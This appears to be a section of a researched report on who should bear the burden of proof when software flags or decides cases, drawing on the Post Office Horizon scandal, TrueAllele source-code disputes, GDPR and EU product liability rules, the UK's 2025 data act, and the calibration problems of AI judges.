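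Grossman also considers products whose quality is too costly to verify. A customer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so a full warranty can replace a description of the car's quality. A developer could likewise promise to compensate anyone falsely accused because of its detector. The promise would be evidence of the detector's accuracy only where people eventually learn which accusations were false. That is likely for a benefit claim that an official can check against employment records, and much less likely for an essay whose author cannot prove how she wrote it.

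### Three questions about one verdict

An accusation based on software raises three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system reliable in general? | Error rates on known cases, lists of known faults | The developer, and the operator for local error rates |
| Did it work properly in this case? | The data that went in, the software version, the logs | The operator |
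| Is the accusation true? | Independent evidence of what the person did | The operator and the person accused |

A reliable program can produce a false result if someone feeds it a list of plane tickets that nobody used. It can also be wrong about a particular person while working as designed, because every detector has a false-alarm rate. An unreliable program can still flag a guilty person by chance.

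An operator that wants to penalise someone should bear the burden of persuasion on all three questions, because it makes the assertion, seeks the change, chose the system and has most of the evidence. The person affected can reasonably bear a burden of production, such as supplying a document she has at home, but she should not lose because a document no longer exists.

The developer should provide evidence of the detector's general reliability, since an operator usually cannot inspect the inside of a product it has bought. If the developer refuses and the operator loses its case as a result, other operators have a reason to buy from developers that will disclose. Under this arrangement, some guilty people will escape a penalty because a developer kept its records secret, and small organisations may find detectors too expensive to defend. These problems are smaller if the strict burden applies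 only to penalties, so that an operator can still open a fair and inexpensive enquiry on the basis of a flag.

A British public authority can have a duty to investigate the general reliability of the software it uses. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Court of Appeal ruling that South Wales Police breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The man who brought the case did not have to prove that the software was biased, which he could hardly have done without access to it. The duty applies only to public authorities, so a private lender has no equivalent obligation to look for bias before using a model.

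### The Post Office and Horizon

The Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a court assumes the answers to the first two questions. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators and staff of theft, false accounting and similar offences. The prosecutions relied on shortfalls reported by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself, so the alleged victim was also the prosecutor and controlled much of the evidence.

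Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which reviews the law, concluded that it was impractical for complex systems. Courts then applied an older presumption about mechanical instruments and assumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not.

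In principle, the presumption moves only the burden of production. Once the defendant raises some evidence of a fault, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, which kept a log of known errors, held the evidence that a branch manager needed. The manager could usually say only that she had not taken the money and did not know where it had gone.

A court dealing with a disputed shortfall needs to know what share of such shortfalls are real. The presumption seems sensible because most computers work properly most of the time, but it does not provide that figure. Suppose that each year the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one branch out of 1,000, and one branch manager in 1,000 steals a similar amount. The software is correct for 99.9% of honest branches, yet half of the shortfalls it reports are false. Axelsson's argument about intrusion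 alarms applies here too.

In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in the Post Office's Horizon software could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and that the original version was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a real loss and leaving the accused to disprove it. In 2024, Parliament took the unusual step of quashing hundreds of other convictions by statute, and the Scottish Parliament did the same for Scotland.

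The presumption outlasted these convictions and was still the law in England and Wales in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming it. Under the old requirement, prosecutors would need a certificate for every text message and till receipt, and a certificate from an employee who has never seen the source code would prove very little. A more useful rule would require prosecutors to disclose more when a defendant disputes the output of a complex system. Before relying on that output, they would have to hand over the list of known faults, the detailed records of the disputed transactions and any audits.

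American rule-makers have proposed putting the burden on the party that relies on the machine. In August 2025, the committee on the federal courts' rules published a draft Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment. It covers machine output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The draft exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. For other output it covers, the party would have to show that the output rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts of the case.

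The draft would not have helped a defendant when the developer testified as an expert, because the existing rule on experts already covers that testimony. It also doesn't give anyone access to source code or test data, so a defendant would still need evidence from elsewhere to challenge a prosecutor's claim that the software is reliable.

### Evidence behind closed doors

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), a study of American and Canadian court cases, describes a circular problem for people who challenge AI systems. A claimant must explain why she needs to see inside the system, but she often cannot do so convincingly until she has seen inside. The company can object that her request is unjustified while withholding the material that would justify it. Many cases end at this stage, before a court has considered whether the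 claim is true.

The clearest examples concern TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015, a California court refused to let a defendant's experts examine its source code, reasoning that they could already understand the method from patents and published articles. But a description of the method does not reveal mistakes in the code, and much of the evidence that TrueAllele worked came from its developer, who testified for the prosecution.

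In 2021, a New Jersey court granted the defence access to TrueAllele's source code, partly because a fault had already been found in a similar program, FST. FST's source code had become available only because a judge in another case ordered its release. An audit found that FST left out some of the genetic data in a way that its documentation did not reveal, and later work showed that this could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven validation studies.

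Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over access to TrueAllele's source code, and the courts refused to order disclosure in 21. Nobody can know how often giving defendants access would have revealed an error without examining the code.

Courts sometimes accept an explanation of one part of a system as if it covered the rest. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a proprietary score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. The defendant could check the information used and see the resulting score, but he could not examine how the score was calculated. The court required that judges receive written warnings about the score's limitations, but this gave the defendant no way to show that his own score was wrong.

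An operator can also make it impossible to learn whether a tool influenced a decision by deleting the tool's records. Canadian immigration officials used a tool called Chinook to display visa applications in spreadsheets, which the government deleted every day. The government said that Chinook organised information and that officers made the decisions themselves. A court accepted this and refused an applicant access to the officers' working notes. A presumption against operators that fail to keep reasonable records would give operators a reason to keep them.

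Cen and colleagues name seven things that companies have and claimants often lack: models, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. Some of these can make up for the lack of others. For example, a claimant who cannot see a model's code may learn enough by running thousands of test cases through it, if she can afford an expert and the computing time.

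They propose a three-part test for courts that have to rule on access:

1. The court asks whether the claimant can prove her case with what she already has, and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. It considers further access only if the answers are no and yes.
2. It compares the requested access with the minimum needed to reproduce the basis of the claim. The request passes if its ratio of benefit to risk is at least as high as the ratio for that minimum.
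3. The company may offer an alternative, such as supervised inspection, if it would let the claimant prove the same things with no worse a ratio.

The first and third parts would be useful to a judge, but the second can give odd results. Suppose the minimum access is worth $50,000 to the claimant and carries a risk of $10,000 to the company, a ratio of 5. Inspecting the source code is worth $300,000 and carries a risk of $100,000, a ratio of 3. The test rules out the inspection, even though its benefit exceeds its risk by $200,000, compared with $40,000 for the minimum. A judge would also struggle to put a dollar value on the benefit or the risk. But the claimant would always get the minimum, which is more than many have received so far.

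### European and British rules

People who suspect that a system discriminates face the same problem in Europe. A claimant generally has to show that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage before the other side must justify the rule. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a customer whose bank automatically refuses her a loan on its website. She can't see why she was refused or whether the bank refuses an unusually large share of women. The burden would shift to the bank if she could produce figures showing that it does, but only the bank has those figures.

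Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

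In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what people may learn about automated decisions that affect them. In Case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the customer's data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. According to Sargeant and colleagues, the explanation must be complete enough for the person to check the decision's accuracy and see how the method led to the result. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

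The ruling mainly helps show whether a system worked properly in a particular case. A customer may learn from an explanation of their credit score that the agency used the wrong address, but not how often the agency misjudges other people. The customer still has to act on the explanation, and someone who cannot afford a lawyer may not get far.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further and changes the burden of proof itself. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product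 was defective.

This presumption applies the logic of the disclosure games to the manufacturer, the party that best fits the games' assumptions. The manufacturer knows its own records and can produce them, and the court can keep them confidential, so its silence can reasonably be held against it. The directive also deals with the devil's proof. If a claimant has excessive difficulty proving a defect or a causal link because the technology is complex, but shows that it is likely, the court must presume it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

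The directive offers little to most people whom a detector wrongly accuses, because it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. Someone who lost only her benefits, job or reputation has no claim under it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered some of those losses. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement, and withdrew it later that year. Claims for those losses therefore depend mostly on national law.

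The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows organisations to make most decisions by software alone, provided they tell the people affected and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also narrows the right to an explanation to decisions that trigger these safeguards. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

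The safeguards apply only if a decision had no "meaningful human involvement". Sargeant and colleagues warn that this gives organisations a reason to add a person who does little more than approve the output. It is still unsettled whether that would count as meaningful. The person affected doesn't know how long a reviewer spent on her case, whereas the organisation can record the time and count how often its reviewers disagree with the software. The organisation should have to prove that the involvement was meaningful, since a claimant could rarely prove otherwise.

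### An AI judge and the unproven fact

The machines discussed so far make an accusation or supply evidence for one. A machine that decides the case must also apply the burden of proof. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (Linna and Linna, 2025) points out that a human judge is not allowed to leave a case undecided because the facts are unclear. The judge must recognise that a fact is unproven and then rule against the party who had to prove it. An AI system that chose the more likely account on weak evidence would skip this step, even if its guess was reasonable.

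The difference between predicting what happened and applying a burden of proof is greatest in a criminal case. Suppose the evidence suggests an 80% probability that the accused is guilty. A system trained to predict what happened would answer "guilty" and be right in four out of five such cases, but a court that requires proof beyond reasonable doubt must acquit. In a civil case, the system might find the evidence in a contract dispute evenly balanced and accept the company's version because companies win most of the disputes in its training data. The company would then win without having to prove its case, though nobody chose that rule.

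Linna and Linna consider poor calibration the main technical obstacle. An AI judge needs an accurate estimate of its own uncertainty to determine that the evidence falls short, and language models are often overconfident.

Better legal research would not solve this, because the statutes and precedents a system can look up don't show whether a particular person was in a particular place on a particular night. The rules about the burden are often unwritten, differ between countries and kinds of case, and contain exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers. Linna and Linna recommend starting with simple cases. They think software might manage the proceedings for repetitive small claims, with a right of appeal to a human judge.

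One possible design would separate finding the facts from applying the burden of proof. A language model would list each fact that a party has to prove and mark it as proven, disproven or unproven, citing the evidence. An ordinary program would then apply the burden for that kind of case. This would make the rule visible and keep the model from changing it unnoticed, but the result would still depend on the model marking facts as unproven when the evidence is lacking. Pavlíček and colleagues found that models did not always do this when the relevant evidence was removed.

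A court could test an AI judge by giving it the same file twice and changing only which party bears the burden of proof. The verdict should change if the evidence is evenly balanced, as the administrative law judge's did in *Schaffer v. Weast*, and stay the same if the evidence settles the matter. If the verdict on an evenly balanced file doesn't change, the system isn't applying the burden of proof.
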